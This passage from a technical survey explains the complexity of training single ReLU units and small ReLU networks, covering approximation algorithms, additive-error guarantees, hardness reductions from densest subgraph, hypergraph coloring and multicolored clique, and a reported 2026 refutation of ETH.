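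Dey and colleagues also tested a faster version of the algorithm on synthetic data of this kind, including sets of 1,000 samples in 50 dimensions. In most cases it reached a lower training error than gradient descent started from zero weights. Gradient descent did better when it started from the algorithm's solution. These experiments favor the method, since a ReLU generated the labels. The comparison with gradient descent is hard to interpret because the paper's gradient formula gives zero when all the weights are zero, so gradient descent would never leave its starting point. Their code presumably used a different convention.

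### Inputs from a benign distribution

Much better factors are possible if the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution, even when the labels are arbitrary. The samples are then drawn at random, and opt is the smallest expected squared error of any ReLU. *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gave the first efficient algorithm with error O(opt) + ε, for ReLUs without a bias. The inputs must have mean zero, uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), as in the standard Gaussian distribution. The algorithm needs d/ε² samples and d²/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

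It replaces the squared error with a convex surrogate, which for one sample is

½([w·x]+)² − y(w·x).

The gradient of this surrogate is ([w·x]+ − y)x. Where the unit is active, it points in the same direction as the gradient of the squared error. Where the unit is inactive, the squared error is flat, but the surrogate still has a slope if the label is not zero, so a gradient descent step on a sample with a positive label moves the unit closer to being active on that sample.

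The squared error on the two samples (1, 1) and (−1, 2) has local minima at w = 1 and w = −2. The surrogate for these samples is ½w² + w, which has only one minimum, at w = −1. The squared error there is 2, which is twice the smallest possible error of 1 at w = −2 but less than the error of 4 at w = 1.

With standard Gaussian inputs, a short calculation shows why the surrogate gives a constant factor. By symmetry, the average of [w·x]+x is w/2, so the surrogate's minimum is at ŵ = 2E[yx], where E denotes the average over the distribution. If w\* is the best weight vector, then

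ŵ − w\* = 2E[(y − [w\*·x]+)x],

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the length of this vector by 2√opt. Moving the weights by a distance L changes the unit's output by at most L in root mean square. The root-mean-square error of ŵ is therefore at most √opt + 2√opt, and its squared error is at most 9·opt. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues extend the argument to log-concave inputs by showing that the surrogate is still strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

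A second algorithm reaches (1 + η)opt + ε for any fixed η > 0 if the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and it may output a function that is not a ReLU. It starts from the first algorithm's weights ŵ and divides the space according to ŵ·x. It predicts zero where ŵ·x is very negative, fits a linear function where ŵ·x is large, and fits a polynomial in between. The running time is polynomial in d for each η, but the exponent is about 1/η³, which is 1,000 for η = 0.1.

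### Arbitrary inputs and predictors other than ReLUs

The NP-hardness results apply to algorithms that must output a ReLU. In *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) give strong evidence that, without assumptions on the inputs, efficient algorithms cannot achieve a constant factor even if they may output any efficient predictor. Their proof starts from parity, the product of K hidden coordinates of a random vector of +1s and −1s. Parity depends only on the sum of those coordinates, which is usually close to zero, so a polynomial of fairly low degree, passed through a ReLU, can match parity on most inputs. If every monomial is a separate input coordinate, the polynomial becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, and a single ReLU has a small error. An algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee could then distinguish parity labels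 from random ones.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues prove that this takes super-polynomial effort for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. Their proof for algorithms in general relies on an assumption about random systems of parity constraints. They could not easily have relied on P ≠ NP alone, because an ordinary NP-hardness proof for unrestricted predictors would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

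### Guarantees from 2022 to 2026

For Gaussian inputs, the main advances since 2020 have been simpler algorithms and results for more general units. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, showed that gradient descent directly on the squared error can get within a constant factor of the smallest error. In their setting, essentially every point where the gradient is zero is approximately optimal, unlike in the set cover data, where every cover gives a local minimum. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, obtained a constant factor under much milder assumptions on the inputs.

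These methods did not cover a ReLU with a very negative bias, which is active on only a small fraction of inputs. In the worst-case problem, a bias is one more weight on an input coordinate that always equals 1, but a constant coordinate does not fit the Gaussian assumption. In *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024) gave the first constant-factor algorithm that works for any bias. They also explain why gradient descent struggles. An error of size u in the labels of half the inputs adds u²/2 to the squared error, but can change the average of yx by an amount proportional to u. When u is tiny, the change in the average is much larger than the added error, and the gradient can point the wrong way.

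Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm first keeps only the samples with large labels and finds the direction in which their inputs are most spread out. It then improves this direction with a reweighted form of gradient descent. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor if it uses the labels only through averages of y times a function of x. Such algorithms include many versions of gradient descent on the squared error.

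*Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the constant factor to every activation function that never decreases and has bounded slope, provided the function is known in advance. The method adds Gaussian noise to the inputs while keeping the labels unchanged. Later that year, *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to know the function in advance.

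In *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (June 2026), Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma still described an error of O(opt) + ε as the benchmark for efficient algorithms. Without assumptions on the inputs, approximating the smallest error within any constant factor is intractable, and even with Gaussian inputs, reaching opt + ε is computationally hard. Their algorithm reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which inputs to label. If the best ReLU is active on a fraction p of Gaussian inputs, the algorithm needs about d + min(1/p, 1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that can only choose from a pool of random inputs needs about d/ε labels in the worst case, unless the pool is super-polynomially large.

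## 2021: Training to within a fixed additive error

An algorithm could guarantee an error at most a fixed amount ε above the smallest possible, instead of within some factor of it. In the 2021 version of their paper, Goel and colleagues gave algorithms with this guarantee that run in polynomial time for any fixed ε and any fixed number of units. They also proved lower bounds on how fast the running time must grow as ε shrinks, but these depend on two assumptions that a result of October 2026 shows are false.

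### The bounded problem

An additive error is meaningful only once we fix a scale. If we multiply every label and every weight by 10, the squared error grows by a factor of 100, so an error within 1 of the minimum on the new data corresponds to an error within 0.01 of the minimum on the old data. If we scale by a large enough factor, an algorithm with any fixed tolerance could train almost exactly, and so could solve set cover.

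Goel and colleagues therefore define the bounded k-ReLU training problem, which has these conditions:

- every input vector has length at most 1;
- every label lies between −k and k;
- each unit's weight vector has length at most 1, and there are no biases;
- the error is the average of the squared errors on the samples, not their total.

The task is to find weights within these limits whose error is at most ε above the minimum under the same limits. For one unit, all-zero weights have an error of at most 1, so the task is trivial unless ε is below 1.

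On this scale, the set cover instances are almost indistinguishable. Needing one more subset raises the total error by γ², where γ = 0.01/M², so with M = 100 subsets the difference is 10⁻¹². Shrinking the inputs and weights to length 1 and averaging over the samples makes it even smaller. After rescaling, even all-zero weights have an average error below 0.01. An algorithm with ε = 0.01 could therefore meet its guarantee by returning all-zero weights, which contain no information about the cover.

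### Training on a random selection

For a fixed ε, most of a large data set is unnecessary. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Draw m samples at random from the training set, with m proportional to k⁴/ε².
2. Find the best bounded network for these m samples by trying every combination of signs and activation patterns, as in the exact algorithm of Arora and colleagues.

The limits on the lengths of the weight vectors are convex constraints, so each combination still gives a convex program. There are 2^(k(m+1)) combinations, and the total time is 2^O(k⁵/ε²)·poly(n, d).

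A generalisation bound justifies the first step. It limits how far a network's average error on a random selection can differ from its average error on the whole set. Here, with high probability, the two differ by at most ε/2 for all bounded networks at once. Let f be the network that the algorithm finds and g the best network for the whole set. The error of f on the whole set is at most ε/2 above its error on the selection, which is no greater than the error of g on the selection. That error is in turn at most ε/2 above the error of g on the whole set. So the error of f on the whole set is at most ε above that of g.

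The number m does not depend on n or d. A class of functions can do well on a selection and badly elsewhere only if it is flexible enough to fit random noise. For linear functions, this flexibility is measured by how large the average of σᵢ(w·xᵢ) can become when w has length at most 1, where each σᵢ = ±1 is a random sign attached to the selected input xᵢ. This average is w·v, where v is the average of the vectors σᵢxᵢ, so it is at most the length of v. The random signs make most of v cancel, which leaves a typical length of at most 1/√m in any dimension. The rectifier at most doubles this value, summing k units multiplies it by k, and squaring the error adds another factor proportional to k. The two average errors therefore differ by an amount proportional to k²/√m, which falls below ε/2 once m is a large enough multiple of k⁴/ε².

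The paper's proof uses a multiple of more than 1,000. Even for one unit and ε = 0.1, this requires over 100,000 samples and 2^100,000 activation patterns, so nobody could run the algorithm as described. Goel and colleagues call their algorithms impractical because their running time grows exponentially with k, and leave open whether a better dependence on k is possible.

In low dimension, a simpler method is to try every weight vector on a fine grid inside the unit ball. For one unit, this takes time (1/ε)^O(d), up to a factor polynomial in n, and it becomes the faster method once ε is well below 1/√(d log d).

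### Why an exact fit makes training cheaper

If some bounded network fits the data exactly, the exponent falls from about k⁵/ε² to about k³/ε, up to logarithmic factors. This is because a sharper generalisation bound applies to networks with no error on the selection. Their error on the whole set is at most about k²/m, so m only has to be about k²/ε.

A single sample shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the best network outputs p, the label is y, and another network outputs p + η. The squared error then changes by

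2η(p − y) + η².

If the best network fits the sample exactly, the first term vanishes and the change is η², so an output accuracy of η = √ε is enough. If the best network misses the label by 1, the change is about 2η in size, so η must be about ε/2.

The time needed for a given accuracy η is about 2^(1/η²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. One way to achieve this is to project the inputs at random onto roughly 1/η² dimensions, which changes every w·x by at most about η, and then run a grid search in the smaller space. The exponent is about 1/ε when η = √ε and about 1/ε² when η is proportional to ε. To prove that training one ReLU needs time 2^Ω(1/ε²) (an exponent of at least a constant times 1/ε²), a proof therefore has to use data on which even the best ReLU has constant error on many labels.

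### Encoding a dense subgraph

Goel and colleagues construct such data from the densest κ-subgraph problem. Given a graph with N vertices and a number κ, the problem is to choose κ vertices with as many edges among them as possible. Their lower bound assumes a new hypothesis about graphs in which no vertex has more than D edges. For every constant C ≥ 1, it asserts, there are a degree D and a δ > 0 such that no algorithm can distinguish the following two cases in time O(2^(δN)):

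- some κ vertices have at least ℓ edges among them;
- every set of κ vertices has fewer than ℓ/C edges.

The training data have one coordinate for each vertex and one for a constant, so d = N + 1. Write w_v for the weight of vertex v, w₀ for the weight of the constant, and τ for w₀/(2√κ). The samples correspond to these equations:

- for the constant: [w₀]+ = 1/√2;
- for each vertex v, a cardinality sample: ½[w_v − τ]+ = 1;
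- for each edge between u and v, an edge sample: ½[w_u + w_v − 3.5τ]+ = 1.

Nearly all the data are copies of the constant's sample, which keeps w₀ close to 1/√2. This uses half of the weight vector's available squared length and leaves the other half for the vertices.

The cardinality samples determine how a good unit distributes the remaining half of its squared length among the vertices. Their labels are far larger than any output the unit can produce, so larger outputs reduce the error. A vertex with weight a > τ contributes (a − τ)/2 to the outputs and uses a² of the squared length. The ratio of a − τ to a² is greatest at a = 2τ. With w₀ = 1/√2 this weight is 1/√(2κ), so κ vertices with this weight use exactly the remaining half. It is therefore best to give κ vertices the weight 2τ and all the others zero.

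Any κ vertices give the same error on the cardinality samples, but the error on the edge samples is lower for sets with more edges. If both ends of an edge have weight 2τ, the sum inside the rectifier is 4τ − 3.5τ = 0.5τ, so the unit is active and the error on that sample falls slightly. If only one end does, the sum is negative and the output is zero.

Take a graph that consists of a triangle and a separate path through three vertices, with κ = 3. Each chosen vertex has weight 0.408. The unit outputs 0.102 on its cardinality sample and 0.051 on the sample for an edge between two chosen vertices. Counting each sample once, the errors are:

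| Chosen vertices | Edges among them | Error on six cardinality samples | Error on five edge samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| the triangle | 3 | 5.42 | 4.70 |
| the path | 2 | 5.42 | 4.80 |
| two from the triangle, one from the path | 1 | 5.42 | 4.90 |

### From weights back to a subgraph

For the converse, suppose every set of κ vertices has few edges. The proof has to show that no bounded weights reach the error that a dense subgraph would allow, including weights that don't correspond to a set of κ vertices at all. It has three steps:

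1. The constant's samples force w₀ to be at least ⅓, so τ is at least 1/(6√κ). Since the squares of the weights sum to at most 1, at most 36κ vertices can have a weight above τ.
2. These vertices also have few edges among them. If they had many, a random κ of them would contain about one edge in 36² on average, and some set of κ vertices would then have too many. With C large enough, edges between vertices of moderate weight can therefore lower the error only a little.
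3. A vertex of large weight could activate edge samples without a chosen neighbor. A weight above 3.5τ does this alone for all the vertex's edges. But a weight of 2.5τ or more yields less output on the cardinality samples for the squared length it uses. Each vertex has at most D edges, and the edge samples have far fewer copies than the cardinality samples, so the loss exceeds the gain.

The difference in average error between the two cases is proportional to 1/√N when D is fixed. Here κ must be proportional to N, because otherwise trying every set of κ vertices would take only 2^o(N) time. The weights and outputs are therefore of order 1/√N. Because the labels are 1, a small change in an output changes the squared error by about twice that amount. If the best unit had fitted the labels exactly, the same change would have affected the error only by an amount of order 1/N.

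An algorithm that trained one bounded ReLU to within ε in time 2^o(1/ε²)·poly(n, d) would therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph in time 2^o(N), contradicting the hypothesis. The bound describes how running time grows as ε shrinks and has little bearing on the tolerances used in practice. For D = 10, the edge samples make up only 10⁻¹⁶ of the data, so the ε in the proof is tiny even for small graphs.

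In these data, ε is 1/√d up to a constant factor. Adding coordinates that are zero in every sample raises d without changing the error, which extends the lower bound to larger ε, up to about 1/√(log d). For ε above that, the algorithm that trains on a random selection of samples takes polynomial time.

The lower bound also requires the output weight vector to have length at most 1. Without this limit, weights slightly above 2 on every vertex would fit all the cardinality samples exactly, for any graph. Goel and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists when the output weight vector may be longer.

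### Exact fits with two or more units

For k ≥ 2, the coloring reduction gives a lower bound on realizable data. Each unit has one weight per vertex of the hypergraph, and a vector of N equal weights with length at most 1 has entries of at most 1/√N. The labels on the vertex samples must therefore also be of order 1/√N, so failing to fit one of these samples gives a squared error of only about 1/N on it.

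The earlier bound on the average error, of order 1/(NM) for M hyperedges, is small because it has to cover colorings that fail on only one hyperedge. To obtain a larger difference, Goel and colleagues start from hypergraphs that either have a proper k-coloring or have a constant fraction of single-colored hyperedges under every k-coloring. They also repeat each vertex's sample once for every hyperedge that contains it, so that errors on a vertex with many hyperedges count more. The smallest average error is then either zero or at least a constant times 1/N, where the constant depends on k.

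The lower bound assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH). According to this hypothesis, for some δ > 0, no 2^o(N)-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas on N variables from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fraction δ of the clauses. Distinguishing the two kinds of hypergraph would then take time 2^Ω(N), so no algorithm could train k ≥ 2 bounded ReLUs to within ε in time 2^o(1/ε)·poly(n, d), even on data that they can fit exactly. The lower bound matches the algorithm's dependence on ε up to logarithmic factors.

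(The paper's sketch of the hypergraph result for more than two colors contains an error. It adds the same k − 2 new vertices to every hyperedge of a hypergraph that is hard to color with two colors. But giving the new vertices one color and all the old ones another always produces a proper coloring. Extra hyperedges that bar the old vertices from all but two colors repair the argument, and the number of vertices grows only by a constant factor.)

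### Proper and improper learning

Lower bounds for training also apply to proper learning, because the distribution a learner samples from can be the training set itself. Conversely, the algorithm that trains on a random selection becomes a proper learner if it draws its m samples from an unknown distribution instead, since the same generalisation bound applies.

An improper learner may output any predictor that is efficient to evaluate. In 2017 Goel, Kanade, Klivans and Thaler showed that such a learner can come within ε of the best bounded ReLU in time 2^O(1/ε)·poly(d). On the interval from −1 to 1, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε approximates the rectifier to within ε. Applied to w·x, this polynomial becomes a weighted sum of products of the input's coordinates, and the squared error is a convex function of those weights. The learner can therefore fit a polynomial directly, without searching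 over activation patterns, and can use kernel methods to avoid listing all the products. On a training set, it finds a predictor with low error but does not find weights for a ReLU.

This result and the lower bound from dense subgraphs together gave what Goel and colleagues describe as the first separation between proper and improper learning of a ReLU. Halving ε doubles the exponent in the improper learner's running time, but under the hypothesis, a proper learner's exponent must roughly quadruple. The limit on lengths also matters for improper learning. If w·x may grow with the dimension, an algorithm that took polynomial time for every fixed ε would also learn sparse parities from noisy labels, which researchers believe is intractable.

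The table lists the bounds, leaving out factors polynomial in n and d.

| Task | Time that suffices | Time ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU, any labels | 2^O(1/ε²) | 2^o(1/ε²) | Densest-subgraph hypothesis |
| One ReLU, any labels, improper | 2^O(1/ε) | – | – |
| k ≥ 2 ReLUs, any labels | 2^O(k⁵/ε²) | 2^o(1/ε) | Gap-ETH |
| k ≥ 2 ReLUs, realizable | 2^O((k³/ε) log³(k/ε)) | 2^o(1/ε) | Gap-ETH |

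### The refutation of both assumptions

In 2021 there was reasonable evidence for the densest-subgraph hypothesis. Goel and colleagues pointed to the Sum-of-Squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large convex programs that is among the strongest general tools for approximation. Earlier work had proved that, even on graphs of bounded degree, these programs give no constant-factor approximation until their level grows in proportion to N. A faster algorithm would also solve a well-studied family of sparse random constraint problems in subexponential time, which Goel and colleagues said would be surprising.

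Other evidence concerned polynomial-time algorithms on general graphs. The algorithm in *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010) can return a subgraph that is less dense than the best one by a factor of about N^(1/4). Alon, Arora and colleagues (2011), in *Inapproximabilty of Densest κ-Subgraph from Average Case Hardness*, ruled out approximation within any constant factor, assuming that certain random problems are hard. Nobody has yet proved hardness assuming only P ≠ NP. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) pointed out in May that approximating the problem had not been proved NP-hard even within a factor of 1.001.

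Gap-ETH is a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT on N variables in time 2^o(N). In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ETH is false, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves satisfiability with any fixed number of literals per clause in time

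2^O(N log log N / √(log N)),

up to polynomial factors. A Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that is still 2^o(N). A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation. An algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable also distinguishes satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable, so Gap-ETH is false too.

The densest-subgraph hypothesis also fails, because on graphs of bounded degree the problem translates into a short 3-SAT formula. The formula has one variable for each vertex, true if the vertex is chosen, and one for each edge, which can be true only if both ends are chosen. A circuit counts the true variables of each kind and checks that there are exactly κ for vertices and at least ℓ for edges. There are at most DN/2 edges, and the counting takes a number of gates proportional to N, so adding one variable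 per gate gives a formula with O(N) variables. The new algorithm therefore solves the problem exactly in time 2^o(N), which contradicts the hypothesis that even a constant-factor approximation is impossible in that time.

Both lower bounds have therefore lost their support, but no faster training algorithm follows, because the reductions only turn graphs and formulas into training data, not the reverse. Computational Complexity makes the same point about ETH in general: its consequences may be true even though the hypothesis is false. The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness results, which assume only P ≠ NP. It also doesn't change what anyone can compute today, because the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

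Slightly weaker assumptions would restore most of the lower bounds. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) proposed the Almost-Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(N^c) for any c < 1. The 2026 algorithm is slower than this for every such c, so it does not refute the hypothesis. For realizable data, Goel and colleagues note that ETH can replace Gap-ETH with a loss of logarithmic factors in the exponent. If Manurangsi's hypothesis replaces ETH, the same argument rules out a running time of 2^((1/ε)^c) for every c < 1.

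For one ReLU, a weaker assumption than the original hypothesis is enough to separate proper from improper learning. In the reduction, 1/ε is proportional to √N, so a proper learner as fast as the improper one would distinguish the two kinds of graph in time 2^O(√N). The separation would therefore follow if distinguishing them takes time 2^(N^c) for some c > ½, an assumption that is consistent with the new algorithm.

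## 2021 to 2022: One ReLU on low-dimensional data

In the earlier reductions for ReLUs, the number of input dimensions, d, grows with the size of the combinatorial problem. Goel and colleagues use one dimension for each subset in the set cover proof, and one for each vertex in the coloring and densest-subgraph proofs, so their results leave open whether training is easy when d is small. The exact algorithm of Arora and colleagues trains one ReLU in polynomial time for any fixed d, but it solves about nᵈ convex programs, so the degree of the polynomial grows with d.

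In 2021 Froese and colleagues gave strong evidence that no algorithm can remove d from the exponent. They chose to study d partly because researchers often assume that real data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a much larger input space. This assumption bears directly on d only if the surface is flat, because the samples can then be rewritten in the surface's own coordinates without changing the training problem, and d can be taken as the surface's dimension.

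### Two kinds of polynomial time

Parameterized complexity measures running time as a function of the input size n and a second number p, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) · nᶜ, where f is any computable function and c is a constant. A problem is in the larger class XP if the exponent may depend on the parameter, as in n^(g(p)). Both running times are polynomial once p is fixed, but they differ greatly in practice.

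The earlier camera problem, known in graph theory as vertex cover, shows the difference. Cameras at t of N junctions must cover every street. Trying every set of t junctions takes about Nᵗ steps, which puts the problem in XP. *Parameterized Algorithms*, by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, uses a better method as its opening example. If a junction has no camera, all its neighbors need one, so the algorithm picks a junction and tries both placing a camera there and placing cameras at all its neighbors. Each option uses at least one camera, so the branching stops after t levels, and the total time is proportional to 2ᵗ · t · N. For 1,000 junctions and ten cameras, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to try, but 2ᵗ · t · N is about ten million.

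Clique appears to have no such shortcut. A clique is a set of vertices that are all adjacent to one another, and the problem is to decide whether a graph with N vertices contains one of size q. Trying every set of q vertices takes about N^q steps. NP-hardness can't show that q has to stay in the exponent, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every fixed q.

Complexity theorists use the class W[1] for this purpose. It lies between FPT and XP, and Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, describe it as the main counterpart of NP in the parameterized theory. Clique, with q as the parameter, is complete for W[1]. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a parameterized reduction, which has to meet two conditions:

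- it runs in time f(p) · nᶜ;
- the new parameter is at most some function of the old one.

A W[1]-hard problem is in FPT only if FPT = W[1], which most researchers think is false. FPT and XP are known to be different classes.

The set cover reduction fails the second condition because the number of subsets, and therefore the dimension, can be arbitrarily large even when the cover is limited to three subsets.

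Earlier results had already shown that training is NP-hard even for k = 1 and that it is in FPT with the number of samples as the parameter. The remaining natural parameter was the dimension.

### The theorem and its loss functions

Froese and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a free bias and measure its error by

Σᵢ |[w·xᵢ + b]+ − yᵢ|ᵖ.

Setting p = 2 gives the squared error, and p = 1 gives the sum of absolute errors. When p is below 1, the loss is a concave function of the absolute error, so a few badly fitted samples affect the total less. For p = 0, the loss is the number of samples that the unit does not fit exactly.

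For every finite p ≥ 0, they prove that training one ReLU is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard with d as the parameter. They also prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, no algorithm can train it in time f(d) · n^o(d) for any computable f. Only this running-time bound depends on ETH.

### Writing a graph as points on circles

The reduction starts from multicolored clique, which is also W[1]-hard. The input is a graph with N vertices, each of which has one of q colors. The question is whether the graph contains a clique with exactly one vertex of each color. (Unlike in the coloring problems, adjacent vertices may have the same color.)

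The training data have d = 2q dimensions, two for each color. Within its color's two dimensions, each vertex becomes a point on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and its other coordinates are zero. The formula

((1 − i²)/(1 + i²), 2i/(1 + i²))

gives a different point for each i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, always with rational coordinates. The first three are (0, 1), (−3/5, 4/5) and (−4/5, 3/5).

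Call a pair of vertices forbidden if they have the same color or are not adjacent, so that they can't both belong to a multicolored clique. The samples are:

- for each vertex, its point, with label 1;
- for each forbidden pair, R copies of the midpoint between its two points, with label 0.

The target error is θ = N − q, and R is a large number that depends on N and q.

The value of w·x + b at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. So if the unit's output is clearly positive on both vertices of a forbidden pair, it is also positive at their midpoint, where the label is 0 and every copy of the midpoint adds to the error. The unit can therefore keep the error low only if the vertices where its output is clearly positive form a multicolored clique.

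The circles allow the unit to select any vertex of each color, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others. If the points of a color lay on a line instead, a second line could isolate only a point at either end.

### From a clique to weights

Suppose the graph has a multicolored clique. Two different points on the circle have an inner product less than 1. Let g be the difference between 1 and the largest of these inner products. In each color's two coordinates, set the weights to 2/g times the point of the chosen vertex, and set the bias to b = 1 − 2/g.

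At a chosen vertex, the inner product of the point with itself is 1, so w·x + b = 2/g + 1 − 2/g = 1, which matches the label. At any other vertex, the inner product with its color's chosen point is at most 1 − g, so

w·x + b ≤ (2/g)(1 − g) + 1 − 2/g = −1.

The unit therefore outputs 0 on each of the N − q other vertices and misses their labels by 1. At most one vertex of a forbidden pair belongs to the clique, so the average at the pair's midpoint is at most (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and the output there is correct. The total error is exactly N − q for every p > 0, because 1ᵖ = 1, and for p = 0, because the unit fails to fit exactly N − q samples.

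### From weights to a clique

For the converse, take the squared error and define

δ = 1/(4(N − q + 1)) and R = ⌈(N − q)/δ²⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose some unit has a total error of at most N − q, and let C be the set of vertices on which its output exceeds δ. The proof has three steps.

1. C contains at least q vertices. Otherwise, at least N − q + 1 vertices would have an output of at most δ, and each would add at least (1 − δ)² ≥ 1 − 2δ to the error. Their total would be at least (1 − 2δ)(N − q + 1) = N − q + ½, which is above the target.
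2. C contains no forbidden pair. If it did, w·x + b would exceed δ at both vertices and therefore at their midpoint. The R copies of the midpoint would add more than Rδ² to the error, which is again above N − q.
3. All the vertices in C are therefore adjacent and have different colors. Since there are only q colors, C contains exactly one vertex of each, so it is a multicolored clique.

R is roughly 16(N − q)³ for large graphs, and there are fewer than N² forbidden pairs, so the number of samples is at most proportional to N⁵. The reduction therefore takes polynomial time. Since d = 2q, it is also a parameterized reduction, so it proves both NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness.

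For other values of p, only δ and the number of copies change. For p = 0, N − q + 1 copies are enough, because missing all of them puts the error above the target. Froese and colleagues note that the idea extends to other loss functions as long as a polynomial number of copies makes a small error at a midpoint push the total loss above the target.

### Four vertices and one edge

Suppose there are two colors with two vertices each, {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}, and the only edge joins a₁ and b₁. These two vertices form a multicolored clique, and the other five pairs are forbidden. The data have four dimensions, and the target error is 4 − 2 = 2. Since N − q + 1 = 3, δ is 1/12 and each midpoint appears 2 · 144 + 1 = 289 times, for a total of 4 + 5 · 289 = 1,449 samples.

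The inner product of (0, 1) and (−3/5, 4/5) is 4/5, so g = 1/5 and 2/g = 10. The weights for the clique are 10 · (0, 1, 0, 1), and the bias is 1 − 10 = −9. They give these values:

| Sample | Input | Label | w·x + b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b₁ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₂ | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Midpoint of a₁ and a₂ | (−0.3, 0.9, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
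| Midpoint of b₁ and b₂ | (0, 0, −0.3, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint of a₁ and b₂ | (0, 0.5, −0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint of a₂ and b₁ | (−0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint of a₂ and b₂ | (−0.3, 0.4, −0.3, 0.4) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The unit misses only the samples for a₂ and b₂, each by 1, so its error is 2 and it meets the target.

Deleting the edge also makes a₁ and b₁ a forbidden pair. Their midpoint (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) then appears 289 times with label 0, and the same unit outputs 1 on every copy. The best unit now fits only one vertex and misses the other three, for an error of 3, so the answer is no.

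Repeating the midpoints is necessary in general. For example, suppose a graph has four colors with two vertices each, and every two vertices of different colors are joined, except that there are no edges between the first two colors, so no multicolored clique exists. There are eight forbidden pairs, four within the colors and four between the first two. If each midpoint appeared only once, the data would consist of eight samples with label 1 and eight with label 0. A unit with zero weights and bias ½ would miss each label by ½, for a total squared error of 16 · ¼ = 4. This equals the target N − q, so the answer would wrongly be yes.

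### Sparse inputs and few distinct values

Training remains W[1]-hard in d even when every label is 0 or 1 and every input has at most four non-zero coordinates. In the hard data, a vertex has at most two non-zero coordinates and a midpoint has at most four. Froese and colleagues left open whether a limit of three would make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

Training one ReLU is hard in low dimension only if the coordinates take many different values. If only σ distinct numbers occur in the inputs, there are at most σᵈ different inputs, however many samples the data set contains. A hyperplane can partition these in at most about σ^(d²) ways, so the enumeration algorithm takes time σ^(d²) · poly(n, d) for one ReLU. Training is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d and σ together. The set cover reduction uses only zeros and ones in its inputs, so its instances are hard only because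 their dimension is high. In the clique reduction, the number of distinct values grows with the number of vertices per color.

Froese and colleagues also expected their result to extend to networks with more units, but did not prove it. A similar result follows from earlier work for the network of Boob and colleagues, in which the output unit is also a ReLU. Deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two point sets in Megiddo's sense is W[1]-hard in the dimension, and Boob and colleagues' reduction from this problem adds only two coordinates. Deciding whether their network can fit data exactly is therefore also W[1]-hard in d. For plain sums of several ReLUs, the corresponding question remained open until 2023.

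### Minimising the largest error

The theorem covers every finite p. As p grows, the largest error dominates the total, so in the limiting case p = ∞, training means minimising the largest error on any sample. Froese and colleagues show how to do this for a single ReLU in polynomial time in any dimension.

The clique data show why the hardness disappears. Repeating a sample doesn't change the largest error, so a midpoint counts no more than a vertex. The constant unit with output ½ misses every label by ½. If there is a forbidden pair, no unit can do better, because an output above ½ at both of its vertices forces an output above ½ at their midpoint. The optimal value is then ½ whether or not the graph contains a multicolored clique.

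The algorithm uses the fact that the largest error determines on which samples the unit may be inactive. Let E be the smallest achievable value of the largest error. If a label y is at most E, the unit may be inactive on that sample, since an output of 0 differs from y by at most E. The only condition is then w·x + b ≤ y + E. If y is larger than E, the output must be positive, so w·x + b must lie between y − E and y + E. Once we know which labels exceed E, all the conditions are linear.

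To find out, sort the distinct positive labels as y₁ < y₂ < … < y_r, and set y₀ = 0 and y_(r+1) = ∞. For a guess s, which means that E lies between y_(s−1) and y_s, solve this linear program:

minimise E, subject to

- y − E ≤ w·x + b ≤ y + E for every sample with a label y ≥ y_s;
- w·x + b ≤ y + E for every other sample;
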